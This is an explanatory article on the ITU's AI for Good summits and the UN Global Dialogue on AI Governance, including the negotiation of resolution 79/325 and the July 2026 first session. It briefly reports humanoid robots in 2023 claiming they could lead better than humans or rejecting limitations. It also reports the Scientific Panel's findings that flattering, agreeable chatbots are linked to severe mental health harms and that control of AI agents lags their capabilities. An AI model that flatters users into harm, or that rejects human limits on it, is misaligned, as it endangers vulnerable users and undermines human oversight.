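# The ITU's AI for Good Global Summit and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

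## The AI for Good summit from 2017 to 2025

AI for Good is a programme of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Its main event is a summit in Geneva on uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in health, farming, education and other fields of development, which the ITU first held in 2017. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how the world should govern AI. It belongs to the UN General Assembly, which created it by resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and it has its own co-chairs. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as that year's summit.

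### What the ITU is and what it can do

Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to make their telegraph lines work together. Its work later expanded to telephones, radio and satellites. After the Second World War it became a "specialized agency" of the UN, which means it has its own treaty, members, budget and elected head. It cooperates with the rest of the UN, but the General Assembly cannot simply give it orders. Besides its 194 member states, the ITU (2025) counts over 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations as members. Corporate members are unusual in the UN system. They pay fees and do much of the technical work, but only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to set the agency's direction and elect its Secretary-General.

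The ITU's binding powers are narrow. The Radio Regulations, the treaty through which states share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, bind governments. The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, have legal force only where a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. The ITU can call meetings, publish standards, train officials and run projects in countries that want them, but it cannot license an AI model, inspect a laboratory or fine a company.

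The ITU has still worked on many AI standards. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), which the Secretary-General sent to the states on the ITU's governing Council, gives a total of over 315, up from over 220 in the 2024 edition. Both totals include drafts as well as published standards. The examples mostly concern telecom network operations, smart cities, energy use, and ways to mark or authenticate AI-made media, rather than rules about who may build a powerful model.

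### Three summits in search of projects

The ITU held the first summit from 7 to 9 June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs technology prize competitions. In its March announcement, the ITU (2017) spoke of speeding up AI solutions to poverty, hunger, disease and environmental damage, and Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, offered the agency as a "neutral platform" for international discussion. In the headline, the ITU described itself as launching a "global dialogue" on AI, eight years before the General Assembly gave the name Global Dialogue on AI Governance to a separate initiative.

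Twenty other UN agencies and more than 70 companies and research institutes were partners in the first summit, according to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017). The ITU's *AI for Good Summit 2018 Overview*, a set of planning slides for the following year, reports that 499 people from 93 countries attended the first summit, with 43% from industry, 29% from the UN and non-governmental organisations, 13% from universities and 9% from governments. About 45 attendees were therefore government officials, while more than 200 came from business.

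In 2018 the organisers wanted projects as well as speeches, so they set up four "breakthrough teams", on satellite imagery, health, smart cities and trust in AI, each under expert chairs. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, led the satellite team. The teams were to work through ideas with mentors and a feedback panel on the second day, then pitch the remaining ones to the full meeting on the third. This process produced 35 proposals, which the ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018) sorts by theme: fifteen in health, nine on trust, seven for cities and four using satellites. One project would have predicted deforestation from satellite images, and others would have detected early signs of vision loss or osteoarthritis.

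By 2019, participants were worrying about what happened after a project was proposed. The third summit's response was an "AI Commons", a shared stock of datasets, models, testing environments and computing power that any project could use. The ITU (2019) described it as the infrastructure that would take projects from promise to worldwide effect, and listed more than twenty supporting organisations, from the Canadian AI institute Mila to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. *AI for Good Global Summit 2019* (2020), a participant's account in a Japanese telecoms journal, adds that an online repository opened the year before the summit held over 150 projects. That figure counts registered projects, whether or not they worked.

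### What became of the health group

The best-documented product of the early summits is the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health. The idea came up among the health proposals of May 2018, and two months later an ITU standards committee set up the group with the World Health Organization (WHO). An ITU focus group is a temporary body that does groundwork for standards, and anyone could join this one for free.

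The group's job was to work out how to test medical AI. A company may report that its software recognises skin cancer as well as a dermatologist does, but nobody can compare such results if every company picks its own test images. The group set up topic groups for different medical problems. Each was to gather specialists, agree on reference data and scoring criteria, publish the method and then promote its use. Besides accuracy, the experts wanted to assess how well a system coped with disturbances, whether it indicated how uncertain its output was, whether a doctor could follow its reasoning, and whether it still worked on patients unlike those in its training data.

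The group had 11 topic groups in 2019 and 24 by the end. It produced 36 deliverables on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation, according to the ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"* page. By the time the group closed on 30 September 2023, its members had concluded that the work needed a permanent body, according to the WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* page. The ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, that July. At its wrap-up meeting, the group decided to pass its mature documents to the new initiative and archive the rest (ITU, 2023).

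After five years of work, there are guidance documents and test procedures, and somebody to maintain them, which is a respectable result for a standards organisation. The ITU page gives the number of documents and topics, but not the number of regulators or hospitals that test software this way. That number would matter most because the guidance is voluntary.

### "All year, always online"

The ITU had planned to hold the fourth summit in Geneva in May 2020, but the pandemic made that impossible. Zhao announced in the ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020) that the summit had gone virtual and would now run "all year, always online". It became a continuing series of webinars, with more frequent sessions during the "Breakthrough Days" from 21 to 30 September 2020, which covered gender equality, food security and pandemics.

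In early 2022 the ITU added a networking site called the Neural Network, which uses AI to compare members' profiles and suggest whom they should meet. Someone with a problem might find someone with a dataset, spare computing capacity, money or advice. According to ITU News' *Artificial intelligence powers AI for Good ‘Neural Network’*, the designers followed the principles of the commons initiative. The site is more modest than the commons described at the 2019 summit, however, because it only introduces people who have resources to people who need them.

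When travel resumed, the ITU kept the online programme going. In its 2025 report to the Council, it counted over 150 online events a year and over 43,000 members on the Neural Network, from more than 180 countries. Membership was up from 27,000 a year earlier, while the reported number of events was unchanged. These are the agency's own figures, and they measure sign-ups and sessions, which require little effort from participants. The ITU also asked for more money in the same report. The programme had by then added start-up contests, a youth robotics competition, regional events and a coalition for AI training, which aimed to teach 10,000 people in 2025. Industry sponsors were still paying for most of AI for Good in 2024.

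### The robots and Sam Altman

The summit was held in person again in July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and ended with what the ITU billed as the world's first press conference with humanoid robots. The moderator told reporters that the purpose was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics (UN, *ITU / Humanoid Robot Presser*, 2023). Nine robots appeared beside their makers, including Sophia, built by Hanson Robotics. The organisers had reason to expect a crowd, because they had reported 3.5 million views for an interview with Sophia in their slides on the 2017 summit.

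The most widely reported exchange was about leadership. Sophia first said that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than people, without the biases and emotions that cloud human decisions. Its creator disagreed, and Sophia then said that people and AI could "create an effective synergy", as Reuters reported in The Korea Times (2023). Farge (2023), also for Reuters, describes a medical robot called Grace that said it would not replace any existing jobs. Its creator, Ben Goertzel, asked, "You sure about that, Grace?" and it replied that it was. When a journalist asked whether the robot Ameca meant to rebel against its maker, Will Jackson, it replied that Jackson had "been nothing but kind to me". The robots also gave differing answers about regulation. Ai-Da, a painting robot, supported stricter rules for some kinds of AI, while Desdemona, a robot singer, said it did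 not believe in limitations.

ITU News' *Working together for a better AI future* calls the questions and answers with the robots "spontaneous, unscripted". But the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2023), said the organisers had not specified how far the answers were scripted or programmed, and that Hanson Robotics' website showed Sophia sometimes uses lines from a team of writers. Farge reports that many of the robots used recent generative AI and that their fluency surprised even their inventors. The nine robots differed, so some answers may have been scripted and others generated. The answers are weak evidence either way, since a robot's promise not to take jobs could be company publicity or text a language model generated to sound like a friendly robot.

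The Australian journalist Alan Kohler (2023) called the event a "media stunt" and objected that mostly male engineers had given nearly all the machines women's faces, names and bodies. PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up* mocked the event. The event did show the machines' limitations, as the organisers had promised. The Associated Press noted awkward pauses, audio trouble and stilted or inconsistent replies.

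The main attraction in 2024 was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 30 May he gave a remote interview to Nicholas Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, who was on stage in Geneva. The interview came at a bad time for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder most closely associated with safety, had just left, and Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, had publicly criticized the company's priorities and joined its rival Anthropic. The quotations below come from Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), an automatic transcript with some obvious errors.

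Thompson asked about interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model produces an answer. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. He defended continuing to release stronger models by saying that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain themselves, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized". The comparison has some force, but people have had much more time to learn how other people go wrong than how AI models do.

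Altman said less about OpenAI itself. Thompson asked him about a proposal that the technology critic Tristan Harris had made on the same stage that morning, to spend a dollar on safety for every dollar spent on making models more powerful. Altman doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of work. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman disagreed with her recollection but declined to go through it point by point. He also declined to answer a question about his old idea of letting much of the world elect representatives to a board governing OpenAI. But he thought it would be "a great project for the UN" to start discussing how to collect humanity's preferences about how AI should behave.

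Press criticism focused on the first of these answers, about how the models work. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*, an Inquirer article, judged it unsatisfactory. The headline is harsher than the exchange, since Altman did claim to know how the systems behave from the outside. It was still an unusually pointed interview of a leading developer for a summit about AI's benefits.

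### How many people came

The published figures rise more than twentyfold between 2017 and 2025, but they do not measure the same thing each year. Most come from the ITU or the UN's news service. A figure for 2018 appears in slides by the Japanese standards body TTC (2019), and one for 2019 appears in the ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019). The 2024 figures are from UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024).

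| Year | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 499 people, 93 countries | ITU | Participants in the summit; the webcast drew over 5,000 more |
| 2018 | Over 700 people, 49 countries | TTC | Participants in the summit |
| 2019 | Over 2,000 people, more than 120 countries | ITU | Participants in the summit, as given on its opening day |
| 2023 | Over 3,000 people | ITU News | Visitors on site at the two-day summit |
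| 2024 | 10,000 in person, over 25,000 online | UN News | Registrations in person, and an online community; no separate count for the governance day |
| 2025 | Over 11,000 people, 169 countries | ITU | The whole week, with a second UN event included |

The reported jump in 2024 is questionable. Two weeks before that summit, the ITU (2024) expected 2,500 participants in Geneva, a quarter of the number UN News later reported as registered in person. Registration was free, and people who register for free events often don't attend. The 2025 total covers both AI for Good and a high-level meeting on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that dates from 2003. The figures for 2017, 2019 and 2023 are the easiest to compare because they count only people at the summit itself. Attendance rose from roughly 500 to 2,000 and then 3,000 in those years, which is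 solid growth but much slower than the headline figures suggest.

### Governance gets its own day

The early summits touched on rules for AI. The 2017 announcement included a promise of guidance on responsible AI development, and trust was one of the four themes in 2018. Rules became a more prominent subject after the release of ChatGPT. Participants in 2023 suggested a registry of AI applications, a global observatory and new international institutions. The ITU held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before the main summit opened.

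The guest list was quite different from 2017's. In its preview, the ITU promised ministers and regulators from over 70 governments, nearly half of them from developing countries, along with companies, academics, civil society and UN agencies. They were to spend the morning comparing how they put AI rules into practice. Public sessions in the afternoon covered safety and risk, the choice between open-source and proprietary language models, and the use of technical standards to carry out policy. In its report to the Council that month, the ITU argued that the day would include developing countries and civil society, which other talks on AI governance often left out. This was a fair argument for an agency that then had 193 member states. The day produced a report with non-binding recommendations.

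In 2025 the ITU renamed the event the AI Governance Dialogue and held it on 10 July, during the summit, with 53 UN partners. Its co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecoms and digital government regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out the result in ten points. The co-chairs wrote that governments should put principles into practice, make policy together with companies, academics and civil society, and ask for transparency about how developers build and test their systems. They also wrote that poorer countries should get training, money and a real part in the decisions. Other points cover AI's demand for energy and water, its uses in fields such as health and farming, technical standards and audits, and compatible national rules.

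The ninth point comes closest to addressing worries about advanced AI. It states that governance of computing power and large foundation models (the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products) becomes more important as the models grow more capable, and it calls for robust risk assessments and accountability. It does not specify who should assess what, or what should follow from a bad result. Nearly everything in the other nine points is also phrased as something that "should" happen, and no government commits to a task or a deadline.

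The document's standing is also a little unclear. Al Mesmar and Bouverot introduce it as their own summary but end by presenting it as the commitment of the diverse stakeholders who took part. They cite more than ten thousand stakeholders from around 170 countries, which is close to the attendance for the entire week and can hardly be the number who took part in one day's policy discussion.

The ten points do not mention the UN's Global Dialogue, which diplomats were still negotiating at the time. On 12 February 2025, the ITU had invited the co-facilitators, the ambassadors in charge of the talks, to a working breakfast to tell them about its AI work. It also hosted their briefing for Geneva's diplomatic missions and a consultation with the UN organisations there. On 26 August, less than seven weeks after the ITU's governance day, the General Assembly adopted the rules for the Dialogue.

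## How the UN created the Global Dialogue and placed it beside the summit

The idea of a regular UN meeting on AI rules came from a group of outside experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set it up in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries. The body published its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Its main complaint was that most of the world had no part in existing talks. Only seven countries had joined all of a group of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and 118 had joined none, according to the press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

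### What the experts asked for and what governments kept

The HLAB made seven recommendations: a scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue, an exchange where standards bodies would compare their work, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The policy dialogue the HLAB proposed was more ambitious than the one that exists now. Governments and others would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York and Geneva, and could focus one meeting on AI's opportunities and the other on its risks. They would also voluntarily share reports of AI incidents too serious for state agencies to handle. The HLAB mentioned AI for Good only as one of several specialised events where the discussion could continue, and did not propose holding the dialogue beside it. Its members also considered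 recommending an international AI agency, but decided against it for the time being.

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, on 22 September 2024. The experts' final report had come out only three days before, so it can hardly have shaped the text, but the experts had influenced the Compact earlier. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, describes a briefing on 25 March 2024 at which they proposed a scientific panel, an annual "contact group" on AI governance and a fund with $10 billion to start. The first draft of the Compact, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, came out a week later and included a panel, a yearly dialogue and a fund, though the fund's target was down to $100 million.

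The United States objected to most of this. In a confidential paper for other governments, which Lynch saw in April 2024, US officials called all proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. They wanted existing agencies to work on AI in their own fields, with the Food and Agriculture Organization looking at food security and the World Meteorological Organization at forecasting. They also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. Lynch, citing diplomats at the UN, also describes a "turf war" in which the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, argued that they already did what the Secretary-General's technology envoy was proposing.

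In the final version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments kept the panel and the dialogue but scaled back most of the other proposals. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* shows that the fund had lost its target amount by late June, and in the end governments only asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". They called on standards bodies to collaborate but did not create an exchange. They sent data governance to a working group under an existing UN commission and asked for a proposal for an office covering digital technology in general. The UN's "central role" in AI governance in the first draft became an "important role".

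American resistance probably explains part of this, since US officials had opposed in writing both the fund and a central role for the UN. But they had also called new panels premature, and governments created one anyway.

The Compact also required the Dialogue to take place "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings", so it needed a host event.

### Eight months of drafts

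The Compact left the details to two ambassadors, Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez of Spain. They opened the talks on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). Their 28 February paper, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), envisaged a Dialogue that would meet at least once a year and have non-binding results.

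The drafters originally planned to hold the Global Dialogue's first session in New York in September 2025 and its second in Geneva in 2026. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) shows that their draft of 19 March did not name AI for Good or any other event as host. CADE is a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. The same draft named the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as contributors to the secretariat. Hosein Badran pointed out on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, that a new forum would need new money and that nobody knew where it would come from.

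On 15 May, the co-facilitators added the ITU's summit to the text, placing the first session beside the 2026 edition, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The drafts give no reason for the choice, but the Compact's condition had narrowed the options, and AI for Good was a UN event about AI that already drew governments to Geneva. By 4 June, the co-facilitators had replaced the ITU's name in the clause on the secretariat with "UN system-wide capacities". They had also dropped a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year.

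The table below tracks three points across the 4 June version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the UN drafts of 24 June and 17 July, and the resolution that the Assembly adopted.

| Version | Venue | Military AI | Result beyond the co-chairs' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Beside AI for Good in 2026 and a New York science and technology forum in 2027 | Mentions that the Compact covers the "non-military domain" | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
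| 24 June | The same, plus a rule that sessions alternate between Geneva and New York | The resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain | A resolution on AI governance, before the review |
| 17 July | No change | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and Dialogue are "limited to" the non-military domain | A negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by companies and others |
| 26 August (final) | No change | No change | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

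The venue barely changed between drafts, but the limit on discussing military AI grew steadily tighter. The opening of a June 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) had no such limit. A resolution that "focuses on" civilian AI would have left some room for a speaker or a scientist to bring up autonomous weapons. The final wording rules that out for both new bodies, but it doesn't define the boundary between civilian and military AI. A company can sell the same general-purpose model to a hospital and to an army, and the Panel will have to decide how far it can discuss such a model.

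The planned outcome of the Dialogue changed from draft to draft and ended up weaker than the June and July versions. The draft of 24 June called for a General Assembly resolution, which would have been a formal decision even if it did not bind states. That version was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In July the co-facilitators proposed a declaration instead, which governments would still have had to negotiate. In August "consultations" replaced "negotiations" and the declaration was dropped. The term "common understandings" could mean a detailed text or a page of generalities. The Group of 77 (2025), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said at the adoption that it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue".

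### A resolution without a vote

The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August, according to the Assembly's record of it. The United States did not sponsor it, but US diplomats had drafted a different AI resolution, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors.

The Assembly adopted the new text on 26 August without a vote because no government asked for one, though some may still have disliked it. The United States was willing to stand alone at the same meeting. It called for a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but it let the AI resolution pass. Russia and Argentina also let it pass, although they had dissociated themselves from the Compact the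 year before, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*.

### What resolution 79/325 sets up

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Each year they write one report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, drawing on existing research, and present it at the Dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe what the evidence shows about a policy but should not tell governments to adopt it. The members can also write briefs on particular themes, and their co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

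The Secretary-General recommends the 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Governments also fought over the selection process. The July draft dropped the requirement that the Secretary-General give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states, but the August text restored it.

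The Dialogue's purpose, in paragraph 4, is mostly about development. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" are to share experience so that AI contributes to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and helps to close digital divides. Seven subjects follow:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries
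- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how well different countries' approaches to governance fit together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" comes before the list, so the Dialogue can take up other subjects. The HLAB's idea of reporting serious AI incidents is not on the list.

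Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, which must include a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, the Panel's report and thematic discussions. Under paragraph 6, the 2026 session was to be "back-to-back in the margins of" AI for Good, and the 2027 session is to be in New York, beside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. These arrangements apply "initially", so the resolution does not guarantee that the Dialogue will return to the ITU's summit when it next meets in Geneva.

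Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who hold the main organising power. For 2026 the President appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write their own summary, which governments do not have to approve. Governments seek agreement only under paragraph 8, when the co-chairs of the 2027 session will hold the consultations on common understandings. Any understandings that governments agree on will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

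The two bodies receive no new budget. In paragraph 10 the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and in paragraph 11 it encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Under paragraph 12 the Assembly may decide at its 82nd session whether to continue the bodies' terms of reference. The 4 June draft had required a review of the bodies at that session ("shall be reviewed").

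The ITU gets rather little from this. The Dialogue takes place beside its summit in 2026, which brings visitors who come for both. The ITU also shares in the staff support, because paragraph 10 mentions the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which it co-chairs with UNESCO. But it doesn't appoint the Dialogue's co-chairs, choose its topics or write its summary, and ITU employees cannot sit on the Panel. In paragraph 9, the Assembly only encourages UN agencies to take the work of both bodies into account when they help countries build AI skills, in keeping with the ITU's independence from the Assembly.

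### The launch in New York

Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, chaired a meeting to launch the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather in New York. The programme, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), listed Guterres, the prime ministers of Spain and Bhutan, and ministers from Costa Rica, the United Arab Emirates and China for the opening. Countries, UN bodies and other organisations then had just over two hours. Individual delegations got three minutes each, with an automatic microphone cut-off, which left time for about forty statements and little discussion.

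*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Guterres as promising that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". He gave the Dialogue three goals: to help build safe AI systems under international law and human oversight, to make national rules work together, and to encourage open innovation. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for real steps on unequal infrastructure and skills, but none of these statements committed anyone to a particular action.

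The United States did not attend. The day before, at a Security Council debate on AI, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". This went further than the American position of 2024, when the Biden administration opposed new UN institutions but wanted the existing ones to do more on AI and sponsored a resolution of its own. The Trump administration objected to global governance in principle and preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology.

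Two large American companies, Microsoft and Meta, came to the launch. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing gaps between countries and the role private investment could play. Meta called for cooperation between governments and companies, but encouraged other countries to follow the White House's AI Action Plan. China used the week to present itself as the defender of poorer countries, warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

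### Early assessments

Stéphane Dujarric, the United Nations spokesman, called the creation of the two bodies a "pathbreaking milestone", and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, saw it as proof that the UN remained relevant.

Mishra and Manger (2025) gave the most careful favourable assessment in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. They praised the resolution for its clear mandates and timelines, and for including more than 100 countries that other processes had largely left out. Manger leads work on UN AI governance at the German foreign office, so this is partly an insider's view, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Both were seriously worried about the UN's digital office, which had only a handful of secure posts and relied on voluntary funding. They feared that technology companies might gain influence through donations, and they called the wait until 2026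 "an eternity in AI timelines".

Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, was less confident about inclusion, objecting that the co-facilitators had invited civil society, academics and companies only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The United Nations' official timeline, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, supports his objection, listing stakeholder sessions on 18 February and 2 April but twelve meetings with member states by mid-June. Stakeholders could send written comments in February, but they had no session on any of the four revisions, which developed the text on the venue, the military limit and the Dialogue's results. In June, while drafting was still under way, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported "serious concerns" about human rights and transparency.

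The two sides were partly talking about different things. The Dialogue is unusually inclusive of governments, which is a real gain for the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives. The negotiations did a poor job of including everyone else. The resolution gives companies, academics and civil society a place in the meetings themselves, but it lets the co-chairs decide how much their participation counts.

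The doubters have the better case about the Dialogue's effect. CSIS argued that the American refusal greatly reduced its near-term relevance, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. That objection would be decisive against a treaty, but it carries less weight here because the Dialogue cannot make rules for any country's companies. Without American consent, governments can still use it to compare laws, hear the Panel's evidence and ask for help with training. The refusal matters more for the 2027 consultations, because an agreement on priorities for advanced AI would leave out the government with the most direct authority over many of the companies that build it.

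## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spent 248 days preparing the Dialogue's first session, by Tammsaar's count. A joint secretariat of four UN bodies supported them. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

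### Consultations and registration

From January 2026, the co-chairs held thematic, regional and online consultations and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means developing the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a representative sample, but the same split appeared again in July. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue after the first session.

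The co-chairs condensed the resolution's seven subjects into four "clusters": AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between countries, safe AI and compatible rules, and human rights with human oversight. Each cluster had its own discussion, and the UN invited governments and outside groups to apply to chair them. Governments had to nominate a minister or someone of similar rank. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-chaired the discussion on safe AI.

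Every member state could attend. Companies, academics and civil society groups had to register beforehand, and the UN had a separate registration for speakers.

### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, are its co-chairs. The members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it as "preliminary" about a week before the Dialogue.

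Their main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give some of the details in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with whatever they say.

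The doubling rate is a problem for a yearly meeting because, if it held, agents would be handling tasks roughly three to six times longer when the Dialogue met again ten months later. The Panel also described the general problem, which is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

The Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. In his opening speech, Guterres drew three warnings from the Panel's report, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the loss of shared truth. He then added proposals that were his own, not the Panel's.

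### Two days at Palexpo

The session took place at Palexpo, the Geneva exhibition centre. It opened with a ten-minute performance combining AI agents and robotics, followed by speeches and an hour on the Panel's report. Government representatives then had two hours for statements and other participants had one, according to the timetable on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The first two thematic discussions ran at the same time that afternoon. On the second day, the programme included another ninety minutes of government statements and a "Dialogue of Dialogues", where participants compared the UN's work with other initiatives.

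According to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's automatic transcript of the opening, Guterres called for common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems, the most capable AI models. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach. Companies would have to test it for child safety under independent oversight, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress to a real person. Among his other requests were that humans make the decisions in policing, justice and healthcare, and that every data centre run on renewable power by 2030.

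He acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but still called for a ban on "killer robots," pointing out that the same models and chips were already on battlefields. Iraq's communications minister also spoke against using AI for lethal weapons. Although speakers could raise military uses, the Dialogue's civilian scope restricts what it can do about them.

When an AFP reporter asked whether anything concrete would come out of the two days, López mentioned the co-chairs' summary and an AI Partnership Hub, where governments and organisations could list existing projects and look for partners, according to the UN's transcript of the press briefing, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres had promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund, but Baerbock could not say how large the fund would be.

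The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme also launched an expanded catalogue of the UN's AI work. UNESCO's Maria Gabriel counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 initiatives involved more than one body, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The low number of joint initiatives suggests that the UN had trouble coordinating its own AI work.

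### What governments wanted

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared the published statements. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in the statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union (EU), Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concluded that countries disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

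That conclusion needs some care, because a country or bloc can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it. Uruguay and Indonesia both belong to the Group of 77, and Indonesia's minister told the Dialogue that human rights, privacy and human oversight must remain central to AI governance. The bloc may have been silent because its joint text covered only what its many members could agree on. Japan was also silent, which makes it hard to describe this as a simple split between rich and poor countries.

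The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, said its law intervenes only where a risk is too high or unacceptable. In its written statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU warned against a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue advances whatever the consequences. It also insisted that the Scientific Panel work free of outside pressure.

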